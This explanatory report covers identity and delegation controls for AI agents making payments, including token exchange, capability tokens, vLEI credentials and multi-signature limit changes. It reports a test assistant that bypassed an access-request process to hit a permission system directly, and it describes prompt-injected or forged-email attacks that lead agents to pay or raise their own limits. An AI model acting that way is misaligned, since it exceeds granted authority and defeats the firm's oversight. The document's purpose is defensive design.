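The SPIFFE ID identifies the invoice agent but doesn't show who it is working for. OAuth can add that. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program exchanges the tokens it has for one that suits its next request.

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay an invoice for 4,800 euros. The agent's program sends two tokens to the firm's authorization server, the service that issues access tokens. The subject token represents the clerk. The actor token represents the agent, and its SPIFFE document could serve here if the server accepts it. The program also specifies where it wants to use the new token and for what. The server validates both tokens, applies the firm's policy and issues a token with contents like these:

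```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "sub": "clerk@firm.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://firm.example/invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "https://payments.firm.example",
  "scope": "invoice.pay",
  "exp": 1796119800
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the firm's authorization server. The subject (`sub`) is the clerk, and the actor (`act`) is the agent working for her. The audience (`aud`) is the only system that should accept the token, and the scope is what the token permits there. The expiry (`exp`), counted in seconds since 1970, is 10:10 UTC on 1 December 2026, so the agent can use a token issued at 10:00 for ten minutes.

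The actor token is optional. Without it, Jones and colleagues explain, the server can issue only an impersonation token, not a delegation token. An impersonation token has no `act` line, so the payment system treats the request as the clerk's own. Even when the server receives both tokens, its policy determines whether the token it issues names both parties. The clerk's token may contain a `may_act` field that identifies who is allowed to act for her, and the server can check the agent against it.

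The standard leaves other security choices to the firm. It allows a server to accept requests from unauthenticated programs, in which case a thief with the clerk's token can exchange it for others. The new token is also not tightly linked to the old one, so if the firm dismisses the clerk at 10:02 and revokes her token, the agent's token may work until 10:10 unless the firm has built a way to pass the revocation on. Each scope in a request also applies to every audience it names, so a program that asks for "read" and "pay" at both the invoice archive and the payment system is asking for all four combinations.

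### When one agent passes the work to another

The invoice agent might hand the payment to a treasury agent, which then makes its own token exchange. The new token names the treasury agent as the actor in its `act` field and puts the invoice agent in a second `act` field nested inside the first. Each further exchange adds a layer, with the earliest actor deepest.

The payment system can log the whole chain of actors, which helps an investigator. But the standard by Jones and colleagues allows it to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor, not on earlier actors. If it follows the standard, it can refuse the treasury agent or refuse payments for this clerk, but it cannot refuse a request because an earlier actor, the invoice agent, was suspended an hour ago. The authorization server has to check for the suspension before it issues the token.

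The nested names warrant caution because the standard does not define how successive servers preserve a delegation path or how a recipient validates one, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They propose six ways of carrying the chain, which differ in how much of it each recipient sees. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a related gap, the lack of one consistent way to describe the actor across different kinds of token.

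Token exchange also does not require a new token to carry narrower rights than the old one; that depends on the server's policy. Kalyanasundaram treats the option to narrow rights as exactly what a chain of agents needs. Nagabhushanaradhya would make narrowing a rule that the relying party can check. Each step in the chain would list its scope, which must fall within the previous holder's scope, and the recipient in one step would have to be the one delegating in the next.

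All of this assumes that agents make the exchange. At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the orchestrator, the agent that started them, so that every request seems to come from the orchestrator. One participant asked how sub-agents could share a credential that is bound to a key. Another thought that existing OAuth mechanisms could prevent the sharing, though they help only where a firm has switched them on.

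### Repairs to the basic token

The example token is a bearer token, which the payment system accepts from anyone who presents it. If the token leaks into a log file, a thief can use it until 10:10. Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, ties the token to a key pair. The agent's program uses its private key to sign a short statement about each request, and the payment system checks the signature against the key named in the token, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. DPoP doesn't stop an agent from paying a forged invoice, because the program will sign the fraudulent payment itself.

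Rich authorization requests replace a vague scope such as `invoice.pay` with a structured description, so the token could permit one payment of 4,800 euros to one supplier for one invoice. The product manager Vivek Vuppala shows why this matters in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried the permission system directly within seconds. Vuppala recommends giving the assistant one named action on one named resource, under its own identity, so that the application can refuse anything else. He adds that neither token exchange nor rich authorization requests determine what an employee may delegate. The organisation has to decide that, and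 the receiving system has to enforce it.

Inside the payment system, one request may pass through a fraud check, a currency service and a ledger. If each forwards the original access token, any of them could reuse it. A transaction token is a short-lived, signed token that carries the context of a single transaction from one internal service to the next. Kalyanasundaram would combine transaction tokens with workload identity, because the tokens can identify both the agent and the person who delegated to it. For now, transaction tokens work mostly within one trust domain, a set of systems under a single authority, though some IETF participants have proposed extending them further.

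The fourth repair concerns applications that other companies run. When an employee connects an agent to one, the firm's identity provider, which handles its logins, records the employee's sign-in. The application then issues the agent a token, a step the firm's administrators usually don't see. Under the identity assertion grant, which the identity company Okta calls Cross App Access, the agent must first obtain a signed assertion from the identity provider. The provider applies the firm's policy and logs the request, and the application exchanges the assertion for an access token. SC Media reports that 25 companies are early adopters. The grant is an official extension of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

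Cross App Access removes the employee from the step in which the agent gets its token. The agent can start with a read-only token and request more access later without asking the employee to approve it, which removes one reason for granting broad access at the outset. But the employee, who might have noticed an odd request, no longer sees it, and the firm's policy becomes the main limit. Anyone who can edit that policy can expand what the agent may do in every connected application. The application, not the identity provider, still sets how long a token lasts.

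### Where the IETF drafts stand

Token exchange is an approved standard, but most of the work on workload identity was unfinished when the WIMSE group met in July 2026. In the table, "last call" means the final round of review before a draft leaves the group.

| Draft | Subject | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity practices | How systems handle workload identity today | Beyond the group, under review by an IETF area director |
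| Workload identity credentials | A certificate or token that binds a name to a key | In last call, with comments on details |
| Workload proof token | Proof that a program holds that key | Little recent progress |
| HTTP signatures | Signed web requests and responses | Last call expected within weeks |
| Mutual TLS | Certificates on both sides of a connection | Stable and close to last call |
| Identifier | The format of workload names | Authors requested last call, more reviewers needed |
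| Architecture | How the parts fit together | Authors requested last call, some inconsistency with the credentials draft |

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a newer draft about agents themselves, treats agents as workloads and describes how existing standards can serve them, without defining new protocols. Its authors work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other technology companies. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, the March version called static API keys an antipattern and required exactly one workload identifier for each agent.

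In July several participants supported adopting the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, while one objected that it conflated definitions. Another doubted that every agent is a workload, and asked whether a program with only a client name and a secret would count. By 9 September the group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. That version is now the group's project but still a draft, so a firm that builds to it now should expect changes.

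### Identity or capability

In every mechanism so far, the payment system first identifies the caller and then works out what that caller may do. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues consider this the wrong starting point. They would have the payment system check whether the request itself comes with proof that it is authorized. A token that carries the right to act, rather than a name to look up, is called a capability.

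The central example, an old one, is a compiler (a program that translates source code) that runs under Bob's identity and writes its output wherever the user tells it to. Bob may write to a log file that holds billing records, but Alice may only read it. Alice names the log as her output file, and the compiler overwrites the billing records because it has Bob's permission to write there. This is the confused deputy again, and the cause, in this analysis, is that Alice names the file while the permission comes from Bob's identity. In a capability system, she would have to give the compiler the right to write to the log along with its name, and she doesn't have that right.

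Capabilities can also enforce narrowing mathematically. Macaroons, one type of capability token, use a keyed hash, written HMAC. It turns a key and a text into a short code that nobody can produce without the key or work backwards from. Let K be a key known only to the payment system:

- s₀ = HMAC(K, token number)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most 5,000 euros per payment")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only supplier 118")

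The invoice agent receives the token number, the first restriction and s₁. It can add the second restriction, compute s₂ and pass the result to a sub-agent without contacting any server. The sub-agent cannot remove the supplier restriction, because that would require s₁, which it cannot recover from s₂. The payment system recomputes the chain from K and then checks the payment against every restriction.

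This guarantee doesn't limit total spending if the token only caps each payment, because every sub-agent with a copy can make further payments up to the cap. Enforcing a daily limit requires a shared record of what the agents have already spent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes Bounded Agents, a system that keeps such budgets. Its guarantee depends on the system deciding on requests one at a time. In some of the other systems the paper surveys, an AI model selects the initial scope, and the mathematics then preserves that scope even if the model chose badly.

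Bucci and colleagues expect online delegation to work as it does offline. People should be able to delegate all or part of a right quickly and withdraw it later. Recipients should be able to pass the right on and combine it with rights from other sources. Someone should be responsible at each step, even when the organisations involved don't trust each other. Bucci and colleagues oppose bans on passing rights on because such bans are easy to evade. A holder who cannot delegate can share a password or relay the other party's requests, and then the log no longer shows who was acting.

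They acknowledge that a capability depends on a secret, and that nobody knows whether an agent can keep one from an attacker with a clever enough prompt. One of their proposals is an ordinary program, without an AI model, that holds the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. On the other side of the dispute, Bu's comment on the agent draft, *Re* (2026), similarly recommended separating the component that uses credentials from the planner that prompt injection might confuse. Names need this protection as much as capabilities do, because a SPIFFE certificate also depends on a private key.

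Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity software company WSO2, argues that firms should extend the identity standards they already use and add new mechanisms only as a last resort. Every agent should have its own identity and a liable owner. OAuth would handle delegation, OpenID Connect would prove identity, and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts, would manage the agent's lifecycle. These standards have had years of testing, and an administrator can use them to list every agent a team owns and shut one down. Otsuka and colleagues think that extending systems designed for humans cannot work, and they call for a design from first principles. Both papers rely on analysis, and neither compares the two approaches in an experiment.

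The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bucci and colleagues include OAuth 2.1 in their list of delegation technologies, and they accept simple random tokens, narrowed through token exchange, as one form of capability. In practice, the camps disagree about where the narrowing should take place. With token exchange, a central server handles each step, so the firm can apply its policy and keep a log, but every party must trust that server and be able to reach it. With macaroons or signed certificates, the holder can narrow the right without a server, even offline, but the firm may learn of it only when somebody uses the token. South concedes that OAuth works well within a single trust domain but may fall short across several, and that chains of agents still lack clear ways to narrow scope. I would therefore choose the existing standards for an invoice agent that uses its own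 firm's payment system, but the argument for capabilities is stronger when sub-agents belong to other firms.

The GitHub attack suggests that a credential's format matters less than how narrow its permissions are. Kalyanasundaram argues that single-purpose tokens would have reduced the attack's impact even with the malicious instructions in place. A capability that covered only the public repository would have had the same effect.

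Narrowing also doesn't control the first grant. An administrator of the authorization server can change its policy so that the next token allows 50,000 euros, and whoever holds K can issue a new macaroon with that cap. The payment system would accept either one.

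## Proving to another company that the agent speaks for the firm: the vLEI and authority records

The firm's payment system accepts the agent's token because it trusts the firm's authorization server, but another company has no reason to trust that server. Suppose the firm also lets its invoice agent reorder office furniture, and the agent sends a supplier an order for chairs worth 4,800 euros. The supplier can't look in the firm's account directory to see whether the agent exists, who sponsors it or what it may spend. It has only a message, perhaps with a valid signature from a key it has never seen. Alexandre Kech notes in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (2026) that such an order looks like any other from the outside. He is chief executive of the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which wants to give the supplier stronger evidence to check.

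### From the foundation to the head of accounts

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code that identifies one company or other organisation worldwide, and financial regulators already use it. GLEIF runs the system under a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions. The codes are public, so anyone can put the firm's LEI on an order. GLEIF therefore created a signed version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), which is a chain of credentials that each refer to the one above.

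| Credential | Who signs it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer credential | GLEIF | This company may issue vLEIs |
| Legal entity credential | Two employees of the issuer, after which the firm's representatives jointly accept it | This is the firm with this LEI |
| Authorization credential | Enough of the firm's representatives to meet its signing threshold | The firm wants this person to hold this role |
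| Official role credential | Two employees of the issuer | This named person holds this role at the firm |

If the firm's finance director signs an order with her own key, the supplier's software can follow the references from her role credential up to GLEIF, which GLEIF's *Introducing the verifiable LEI (vLEI)* calls the "Root of Trust". At each step, the software verifies the signature and checks whether anyone has revoked the credential. The supplier doesn't need to have dealt with the firm before.

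GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) requires the issuer to confirm the person's name and role in an official public source, such as a business registry. If that fails, the issuer can accept notarised articles or board minutes, but not a page on the firm's website. If it still can't confirm the role, it must not issue the credential.

The firm can then use an "engagement context role" credential instead, which covers functional roles. According to GLEIF's *Digital Identification and Verification using LEIs*, a firm can issue and revoke these itself. A head of accounts rarely appears in a business registry, so she would probably have this kind of credential. The supplier could still be sure which firm she works for, but if the firm issued the credential itself, only the firm would be vouching for her role.

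### Joint signatures and revocation

The firm's authorised representatives sign for it. GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) recommends at least three if the firm has that many suitable people. If there are two or more representatives, at least two must sign. A firm with only one employee or authorised signatory needs one signature.

Before the firm gets its credential, an employee of the issuer meets the firm's representatives over live video, in one or more sessions. The rules prohibit video filters and avatars. The employee compares each person with the identity document presented earlier, then sends a challenge message made for that session. Each representative signs the message with the private key they will later use to sign for the firm, which shows that the person on the screen controls that key.

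These rules make it hard for one dishonest person to invent a finance director. At a firm with several representatives, that person would need a second representative to sign the authorization, and would then have to deceive or recruit two of the issuer's employees. GLEIF also monitors the issuers' logs for firm and official role credentials that an issuer created but didn't report.

When the finance director leaves or changes jobs, the firm must have her role credential revoked. Its representatives first revoke the authorization behind the credential, and the issuer must then revoke the credential within an agreed time. GLEIF removes her name from the firm's public page. If the firm asks the issuer to revoke the firm's own credential, enough representatives must sign the request, so that one representative can't get it revoked alone.

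A firm can also lose its credentials through no fault of its own. If GLEIF revokes an issuer's credential, the credentials that depend on it become invalid after a 90-day grace period. The firm has that long to get new ones from another issuer.

Revocation protects the supplier only if the supplier has up-to-date information. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper that doesn't represent the foundation's official position, estimates that software can verify a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it already holds recent copies of the keys and revocation records. If it has to fetch them all, it may need several seconds. At 28 million consumer payments a day, verification with stored copies would take less than one server working all day, while fetching everything each time would take thousands.

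Companies with many transactions will therefore want to reuse saved copies, but then a role that the firm revoked at nine may still pass a check at noon. A furniture supplier shipping 4,800 euros' worth of chairs can easily wait a few seconds for a fresh check.

### What GLEIF proposes for agents

None of this covers the invoice agent yet. The official role credential has a field for a person's legal name, exactly as it appears on the identity document she presented. If the finance director lent the agent her key, the supplier would receive an order that she had never seen but that carried her genuine signature. This would again be impersonation, and now another company would be relying on the signature.

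GLEIF's working paper proposes an Agent Mandate Credential, which would sit below the role credentials. In its main example, a chief financial officer gives a treasury agent a mandate to exchange currencies, up to a certain amount and for a limited period. The agent sends its instruction to a payment provider along with the whole chain of credentials, from the firm's LEI through the officer's role to the mandate. The provider verifies the chain, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and checks that the transaction is within its limits. The agent never handles the provider's credentials for the payment network. The agent's identifier would also descend from the officer's, and the log of her keys would record the link, tying the agent to her from its creation.

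In the chair example, the mandate could let the agent order from listed furniture suppliers, up to 5,000 euros per order, until the end of the year. The supplier would learn which firm is ordering, which officer appointed the agent and whether the order falls within the appointment, none of which it could learn from an unknown key's signature alone.

GLEIF has yet to define the mandate's fields, and its paper describes the design in two ways. In the main text, the mandate serves as the agent's identity, and a second, linked credential holds the agent's permissions and limits. In an annex, the mandate itself contains the limits. With two credentials, a firm that raises the cap from 5,000 to 50,000 euros can replace the one with the limits without changing the agent's identity.

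Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, also separates the two. He calls the document that transfers authority a delegation grant, and describes the supplier's check as a function:

Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → true or false

Here C is the set of identity credentials, π is the proof that the sender controls them, and Δ is the chain of grants leading back to someone the supplier trusts. P is the supplier's policy, and S is the revocation information. The result is true only if every part holds, so a genuine identity with an expired grant fails. He presents this as a conceptual architecture.

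The officer in GLEIF's example issues the mandate alone. The authorization for her role needs the firm's joint signature, but the example mentions no second signature on the mandate, which sets the agent's limits. She could presumably raise the cap by issuing a new mandate herself. The paper says that large payments often need a second person and that the credentials must support several signatures, but it discusses this only for payments, not for changes to the agent's limits.

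Somebody also has to check each transaction against conditions that a credential can't contain, such as today's sanctions list or the amount already spent this month. GLEIF considers five parties that could do this: the buyer's bank, the payment network, an identity provider such as GLEIF itself, a specialised start-up, and the buyer. It declines to pick one because each has commercial reasons to want the role. If the buyer does it, the supplier again has to rely on checks inside the buyer's firm that the supplier can't see.

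A mandate also doesn't show that the agent is still running the configuration the officer approved. GLEIF suggests adding signed evidence about the workload, such as the container image's fingerprint. It considers the most realistic short-term approach to be for the buyer to collect this evidence from its cloud provider and sign it. The supplier would then have the buyer's signed statement about its own software, which helps in a later dispute but is weaker than evidence directly from the cloud provider.

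GLEIF's paper includes a plan for a supplier-payment pilot, which came out of a workshop, but no one has run it. An agent would match an invoice to a purchase order, confirm the delivery and submit a payment with its mandate. The pilot would leave out chains of several agents. The Bank for International Settlements tested the vLEI with commercial banks and financial technology companies in a prototype called Project Aperta, but that project was about sharing financial data across borders. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* mentions AI agents only as a possible further use.

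*AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026) proposes linking the vLEI to a protocol called AGTP. It is an independent draft from the company Nomotic, dated 30 October, and neither GLEIF nor the IETF has adopted it as a standard.

### One authority record for people and agents

A mandate records what the officer allowed when she signed it, so it doesn't show how much the agent has spent since or whether someone changed the bank account on an invoice after a manager approved it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) specifies a protocol that is meant to check both just before money moves. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, which owns the protocol.

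The firm keeps one versioned record of which employees and agents may act for it, for what purpose, within what limits, and with how many approvers. In the paper's example, a finance director may approve payments up to 100,000 dollars but needs a second approver above 25,000. She may delegate authority to a purchasing agent for payments to approved suppliers, up to 5,000 dollars per payment and 25,000 per month, but the agent may not delegate it further.

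Her grant to the agent goes into a log in which nobody can edit earlier entries. To lower the limit, she adds a new entry, so an investigator can reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do on any past date. The control software looks up the current state of the authority each time the agent tries to use it, so an entry alone doesn't entitle the agent to anything.

With the same limits in euros, the invoice agent's payment for the chairs would go like this:

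1. The agent proves that it is the registered software, using a key from a protected store, and proposes to pay the supplier 4,800 euros.
2. The control software writes the payment in a fixed format, with the payer, the supplier's bank account, the amount, the currency, an expiry time and other details. It computes a hash of this text, which changes if any detail does.
3. It checks the current authority record, the agent's grant, the firm's policy and outside evidence such as sanctions lists.
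4. It reserves 4,800 euros of the agent's monthly allowance, so no other payment can use that amount.
5. It issues a credential that is good for this one payment and expires within seconds or minutes.
6. An adapter in front of the bank recomputes the hash from the instruction the bank will actually receive. If the hash matches and the credential is unused, the adapter marks the credential as used and submits the payment.
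7. The system records the outcome. If the bank's answer never arrives, the adapter has to find out what happened before it tries again, since a blind retry could pay the supplier twice.

The protocol allows the payment only if ten conditions all hold, among them valid authority, a reservation, any required approvals and a matching hash. One condition limits the age of the information about revocations:

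current time − time of the last status report ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the firm's policy)

If the risk level allows a report to be ten minutes old but the firm's policy allows only five, a six-minute-old report fails and the software must fetch a new one. For a new supplier or a changed bank account, the software must always check live. The firm therefore sets the trade-off between speed and freshness in the vLEI chain as a number that an auditor can inspect.

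The reservation stops simultaneous payments from together exceeding the monthly limit. Suppose the agent has 5,000 euros left this month and two payments of 4,000 euros arrive at the same moment. If each were checked against that amount separately, both would pass. With the reservation, the first payment's 4,000 euros are set aside, so the second payment fails. The monthly limit also caps the loss from a series of small forged invoices at 25,000 euros.

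An invoice for 50,000 euros from a new supplier is beyond the agent's authority, so it can only prepare the payment. The finance director and a second approver must approve the same hash. If someone swaps the bank account after the first approval, the hash changes and that approval no longer counts. Their approval covers only this payment, and the agent's cap stays at 5,000 euros. In the example, the company's governing body adopted the authority record, which limits what the director may delegate. She would presumably need that body to amend the record before raising the agent's cap to 50,000 euros, which is a stronger safeguard than the lone officer's signature in GLEIF's example.

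The protocol can also give the supplier a document that shows the agent's authority without the rest of the record. The supplier could see that the agent may buy furniture for up to 5,000 euros, but not how much the finance director may spend.

All of this is a specification, and Blackburn and colleagues report no test results. They call their payment scenario illustrative, so there is no evidence yet of how the reservations perform under heavy load or how well the adapter withstands an attack. They draw on ChainIT's existing platform and patents, but describe the company's payment product only as "intended to serve" as the point of enforcement.

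Banks and card networks don't generally accept such credentials, so each bank or network needs an adapter or a separate authorization step. The credential would give no protection if the agent could reach the bank by another route. The supplier would also have to trust ChainIT's signing keys, and the paper lists a compromise of ChainIT's infrastructure among the remaining risks. GLEIF's keys are a similar point of failure, but public authorities oversee GLEIF.

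### Signed payment mandates and the EU business wallet

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in 2025, records the buyer's consent in a signed mandate that either confirms one purchase or sets rules under which the agent may buy later. The aim is a trail from intention to payment that nobody can deny afterwards. Blackburn and colleagues describe how a hash binds the mandate to the contents of the transaction, and they cite work by Lan and colleagues that adds a use-once check to stop someone from replaying a mandate. This suits a consumer who spends her own money. When an employee signs for a firm, the supplier also has to know that she may commit the firm, which a role credential or an authority record can show. GLEIF leaves open how its agent mandate would work with AP2. The card networks are further along in practice. GLEIF reports that Visa and Mastercard have processed agents'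 payments in production since December 2025.

The European Union's business wallet could one day carry such proofs. It is meant to let companies hold and present official credentials digitally, and the EU's identity rules allow a company's LEI as an optional entry. But GLEIF still described the framework as under development in September 2026, so a supplier can't count on it yet. GLEIF also thinks the framework would need additions to support agents, including delegation and provable mandates. In February, the WE BUILD consortium, whose members include Bosch, Ericsson and Visa Europe, proposed extending the wallet's trust framework to AI agents, but its informal paper did not set out a specific architecture.

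### A genuine credential and an unwanted order

Now suppose the agent ordered the chairs because of a forged email from a "colleague", and nobody at the firm wants them. The finance director did appoint the agent, the mandate is current, the supplier is on the list and 4,800 euros is below the cap. Every check in the vLEI chain succeeds, as would every check in *Provable Authority*. The hash can include a fingerprint of the invoice, but if the invoice is forged, the hash just links the payment to the forged invoice.

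Under GLEIF's rules, a valid credential does not assert that the firm is honest or safe to do business with, or that it will fulfil any intended purpose. The firm accepts liability for its representatives' misuse of the credentials, but whether it must pay for these chairs is a legal question. Blackburn and colleagues also exclude cases in which an authorised person is deceived about an invoice, several approvers collude, or an attacker controls the genuine software while that software can still use its key.

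The credentials are still useful to the supplier, because they rule out a stranger with a copied LEI and an agent that exceeds its mandate. They also identify the officer who appointed the agent. If the firm has never bought more than six chairs at a time and its agent orders forty, the supplier has to check with somebody at the firm, and it should use a phone number it had before the order arrived.

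## Requiring several signatures before an agent's permissions change

The supplier in the chair example can confirm that the order falls within the agent's limits, but not whether anyone at the firm questioned those limits, because in GLEIF's example one officer issues the mandate alone. A firm that wants several people to approve permission changes has to define which changes need their approval. Research gives little guidance on this because most of it deals with how users set permissions initially. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions and tried out five commercial agents. The commercial agents let users change permissions later, an option largely missing from the proposals.

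### Eight ways to loosen a limit

The Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (AESP), from March 2026, is an exception, designed for agents that spend a person's cryptocurrency. Each agent has a written policy, and software checks every payment against it before the signing key is used. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes eight types of change to such a policy. The middle column below applies them to the invoice agent.

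| Change to the policy | Effect on the invoice agent | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a spending limit | It can pay 50,000 euros at once instead of 5,000 | Fingerprint or face scan |
| Widening the scope | It can negotiate prices as well as pay | Fingerprint or face scan |
| Emptying the list of recipients | It can pay anybody | Fingerprint or face scan |
| Adding a recipient | It can pay one more supplier | Confirm on screen |
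| Removing the time window | It can pay at three in the morning | Confirm on screen |
| Lowering the minimum balance | It can run the account closer to zero | Confirm on screen |
| Ending the review of the first payment | Its first payment needs no human check | Confirm on screen |
| Extending the expiry date | It keeps its authority for longer | Confirm on screen |

Emptying the recipient list is included here because AESP checks the recipient only if that list has entries. A clerk who deletes the last supplier, perhaps to stop all payments, would instead allow payments to anyone. A firm that designs its own system can avoid this by making an empty list block all payments.

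The eight types don't cover every way to loosen a policy. For example, they don't include extending the agent's working hours from 9–17 to 0–23, because that widens the time window without removing it. AESP requires the owner's signature for any policy change, so no one could make this edit without her knowledge, but Wang doesn't assign it a confirmation level.

A firm can also raise the cap by adding a second policy. AESP approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it, so the firm could leave the 5,000-euro policy unchanged and add one that allows 50,000. Wang makes the owner responsible for not issuing policies that are too broad. A firm that requires several signatures to edit a policy must therefore require them to add one too.

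An agent may also be able to change its own limits by editing a file. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help scientists run computations. The agents can edit files in the user's project without asking, but must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because their own permission settings may be stored there.

AESP requires one signature, always from the owner. Her fingerprint shows that she is holding her phone, but nobody else has to agree. Wang also excludes a compromised phone from the protocol's guarantees, so an attacker who controls the phone can approve all eight kinds of change. This may be acceptable for a person spending her own money. A firm can reuse the eight kinds but has to add the requirement that several people sign. The system is also unproven, since Wang has published the software with 208 automated tests but deferred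 the results on security and speed to a later report.

### Raising the cap under a 3-of-5 rule

Suppose the firm names five approvers: the finance director, the head of procurement, the head of IT security, the company lawyer and the head of internal audit. Any three of them can loosen the invoice agent's limits. The head of accounts, who is not one of the five, asks for the cap to go from 5,000 to 50,000 euros. Her request becomes a proposal like this:

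```json
{
  "system": "payments.firm.example",
  "agent": "spiffe://firm.example/invoice-agent",
  "old_policy": {
    "version": 7,
    "max_per_payment_eur": 5000,
    "max_per_month_eur": 200000,
    "supplier_list": "sha256:9c1f04...",
    "expires": "2027-06-30"
  },
  "new_policy": {
    "version": 8,
    "max_per_payment_eur": 50000,
    "max_per_month_eur": 200000,
    "supplier_list": "sha256:9c1f04...",
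    "expires": "2027-06-30"
  },
  "nonce": "b41e7c...",
  "sign_before": "2026-12-04T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The approvers see both policies in full, so they can check that only the cap and the version number differ. They can also see that the monthly limit stays at 200,000 euros, so the worst-case monthly total does not change.

1. The control software writes the proposal in a fixed format, so that every copy is identical to the last character.
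2. Each approver's device displays the proposal and computes its hash.
3. An approver who agrees signs the hash with her private key.
4. The software sends the proposal and the signatures to the payment system, which enforces the cap.
5. The payment system recomputes the hash and verifies each signature against its own list of the five approvers' public keys.
6. It confirms that version 7 is still in force, that the nonce is new and that the deadline has not passed.
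7. It confirms that at least three different approvers signed and that none of them made the request.
8. It replaces version 7 with version 8, marks the nonce as used and stores the proposal with the signatures.

The nonce is a random number that the payment system accepts only once. Suppose the firm raises the cap to 50,000 euros in December, then lowers it in March because the agent has mismatched several invoices. The December signatures are still mathematically valid, so without a nonce or a version number somebody could present them again and restore the higher cap. AESP includes a nonce in the payment agreements that agents sign with each other. The certificate that ties a policy to an agent lists a creation date and an expiry date, but no nonce.

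Including the old policy also stops approvers from changing a policy they haven't reviewed. If somebody adds forty suppliers while the proposal is waiting for its third signature, the approvers have agreed to a higher cap for a shorter list. The payment system would reject the proposal because version 7 is no longer in force. The proposal's deadline prevents an approver from completing it months later, when the first two signers have forgotten their reasons. This deadline is separate from the policy's expiry date, after which the agent can't pay at all.

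The signed text includes the name of the payment system so that an approval for the test system can't work on the live one. AESP gets the same protection from EIP-712, a standard for signing structured data. Wang also requires the signing software to read the content of a payment instead of signing a hash that someone else supplies. Step 2 applies this rule to the approvers, whose devices compute the hash from the text on the screen.

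Requiring several signatures doesn't help if the agent can edit the policy directly. AESP keeps the policy, budget counters and signing key in a separate process, so the agent can request a change but can't make one. Wang warns that a deployment loses this protection entirely if the agent can reach the signing functions by another route. *aiAuthZ* (2026) goes further and puts the policy and keys on a different machine, so a hijacked agent has no credentials to rewrite its own rules or forge an approval. But in that system a user's policy overrides the workspace policy. If the firm required three signatures only for changes to the workspace policy, somebody could raise the cap in the user's policy instead.

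A database administrator who can edit the payment system's settings can change an agent's payment cap to 50,000 without any signatures. To prevent this, the firm has to make a signed proposal the only way to change the cap, whether it builds the check itself or buys an approval service.

### Three signatures to loosen, one to tighten

If the firm lowers the cap by mistake, some invoices wait for staff and a few suppliers complain, whereas if it raises the cap by mistake, 50,000 euros may leave the account for good. Speed also matters more when tightening permissions, because an agent that is paying the wrong companies will continue while the firm looks for a third approver. It therefore makes sense to let any one approver lower a limit or stop the agent, but require three to raise a limit.

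AESP has a similar asymmetry. All eight of its types loosen a policy, and the owner can freeze an agent at any time. A freeze rejects the agent's pending requests, blocks new ones and survives a restart, but it doesn't recall payments that the software has already signed. Ending a freeze would restore the agent's authority, so the firm should require more signatures to end one than to start one.

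The software has to determine whether a change loosens or tightens the policy, since the person submitting it could mislabel it to avoid the extra signatures. A proposal that lowers the cap to 4,000 euros and adds a supplier should need three signatures, because adding the supplier loosens the policy. The single-signature route also lets any one approver disrupt the business, for example by stopping all supplier payments. The firm can accept that risk if its staff can still pay urgent invoices by hand.

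The agent may request a higher cap, and it may well be the first to notice that invoices are piling up, but it shouldn't vote on the request. If a malicious invoice caused it to request the increase, the same invoice can cause it to sign. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to approve it. A rejected request ends there, and one that nobody answers in time either ends or stays on hold. Ending an unanswered request for a higher cap is safer, because the agent keeps its old limit. AESP also prevents an agent from approving its sub-agents' requests and sends them all to the human owner.

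A different rule appears in *Quantifying Trust* (2026), which proposes a kind of insurance for jobs that agents do. Three parties can sign the release of funds: the customer's assistant agent (A), an underwriter who insures the job (U) and the human customer (H). The condition is

release = A and (U or H)

The paper describes this as a 2-of-3 rule in which the agent must be one of the signers. If the agent signs everything it requests, the rule becomes 1-of-2, because either the underwriter or the customer can approve a request alone. That may be enough for one insured payment. But if the same rule applied to raising the cap, one person could approve whatever a manipulated agent asked for, and a broken agent could block every change by not signing.

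### Changing the rule itself

An attacker who can't get three signatures may try to change the rule to 1-of-5 or add accomplices to the list of approvers. The firm therefore has to protect the threshold, the list and the definition of a loosening change at least as well as the cap, for example by requiring four signatures to change them. Three corrupt approvers could then still raise the cap, but they couldn't remove the other two approvers and take permanent control.

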